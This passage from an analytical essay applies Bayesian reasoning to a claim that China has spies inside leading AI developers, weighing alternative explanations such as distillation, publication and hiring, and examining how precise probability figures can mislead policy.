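People often cite China's rapid progress in AI as a sign of espionage. Coxon told his interviewer it comes from "copying and stealing" from the United States. Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei count in NDTV's article.

The number of models matters less than how much more likely such progress is with espionage than without it. It has several other explanations:

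- **Independent invention.** China trains many of the people who could make the same discoveries. Antena 3 cites the think tank MacroPolo's finding that researchers from China made up 38 per cent of top AI specialists working in the United States, slightly more than Americans.
- **Publication.** Developers and universities publish many of their methods, and some companies release whole models.
- **Hiring.** A researcher who changes employer takes general skills along, and this is usually legal.
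- **Distillation.** A company can train its model on a rival's answers without entering the rival's systems. American security agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this, as reported by Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agencies named six companies and said they had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

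Coxon himself attributed a significant part of China's progress to distillation. If rapid progress were 90 per cent likely with systematic collection of insights and 80 per cent likely without it, the likelihood ratio would be 1.125. Observing rapid progress would then raise the estimated probability of collection from 10 per cent to 11 per cent.

Forecasts can set a limit on how much a rival's success should change the estimate. Readers of the forecasting newsletter Sentinel have discussed its 73 per cent forecast that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Fable, on a combined index of AI benchmarks, by March 2027. Suppose an observer accepts that forecast and puts the chance of systematic collection at 10 per cent. Even if collection guaranteed such a model, its arrival could raise her estimate to no more than:

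10 ÷ 73 = 14 per cent

Progress that people already expected cannot be strong evidence of a hidden cause. The 73 per cent may include some allowance for theft, but this doesn't affect the limit.

A more specific resemblance would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a rival's code contained the same pointless setting as a developer's unpublished code. If the chance of this were 20 per cent with systematic collection and 0.1 per cent without it, the likelihood ratio would be 200, and a 10 per cent estimate would rise to 96 per cent. The 0.1 per cent would also have to include innocent explanations, such as a former employee reusing the setting from habit.

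### Does the model only restate its assumptions?

The model's results depend largely on its assumptions. Every input that determines how often penetrations happen is a guess, and estimates of the probability of any access range from 9 per cent to near certainty. The only evidence in the calculation from AI developers themselves is their silence, and its effect depends on d, which is also uncertain. Someone who was already sure that China had penetrated the labs could choose inputs that produced that conclusion.

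Anyone who chooses a probability of penetration also commits to other claims that people can check. A 90 per cent chance that at least one spy is inside a leading developer now implies an average of 2.3 spies at any time. If they were hackers who stayed six months each, states would have had to succeed about 18 times in four years. If each case had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public (d = 0.1), the chance that none had done so would be 16 per cent.

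If the spies were employees who stayed for two years, fewer than five recruitments would be enough, and the chance that no case had become public would be 63 per cent. Coxon's claim is therefore easier to reconcile with the public record if he meant recruited staff. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, however, recruiting that many people would take about 230 approaches a year. If a fifth of those who refused told their employer, the five developers would together receive about 46 reports a year, which their security departments could confirm or rule out.

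### Does a precise number mislead policy?

Stating a guess as a percentage can make it seem better supported than it is, especially once people repeat it without the inputs. NDTV's headline on Coxon's interview, "China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI: Former Researcher", left out his 10 per cent of doubt. Infobae reports that he also expects American AI companies to be barred from employing Chinese citizens, which he called sad because they are his friends. His 90 per cent estimate doesn't justify such a ban, because it concerns the companies as a whole and not any individual.

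Officials who decide how much to spend on security would still have to guess at the risk if a report left out numbers, and "likely" can mean 55 per cent to one reader and 95 per cent to another. A range given with its inputs is harder to misuse than a percentage alone or a vague word.

For many decisions, a rough figure is also enough. Suppose a security measure costs $5 million and would halve the chance of a theft that would do $1 billion of damage. It is worth buying if the chance of theft is above 1 per cent. The figures for theft in the table of estimates before and after silence range from 2 to 24 per cent, so the decision is the same for all of them. But with the middle inputs alone, the chance is 1.1 per cent, and a small change in one guess would reverse the decision.
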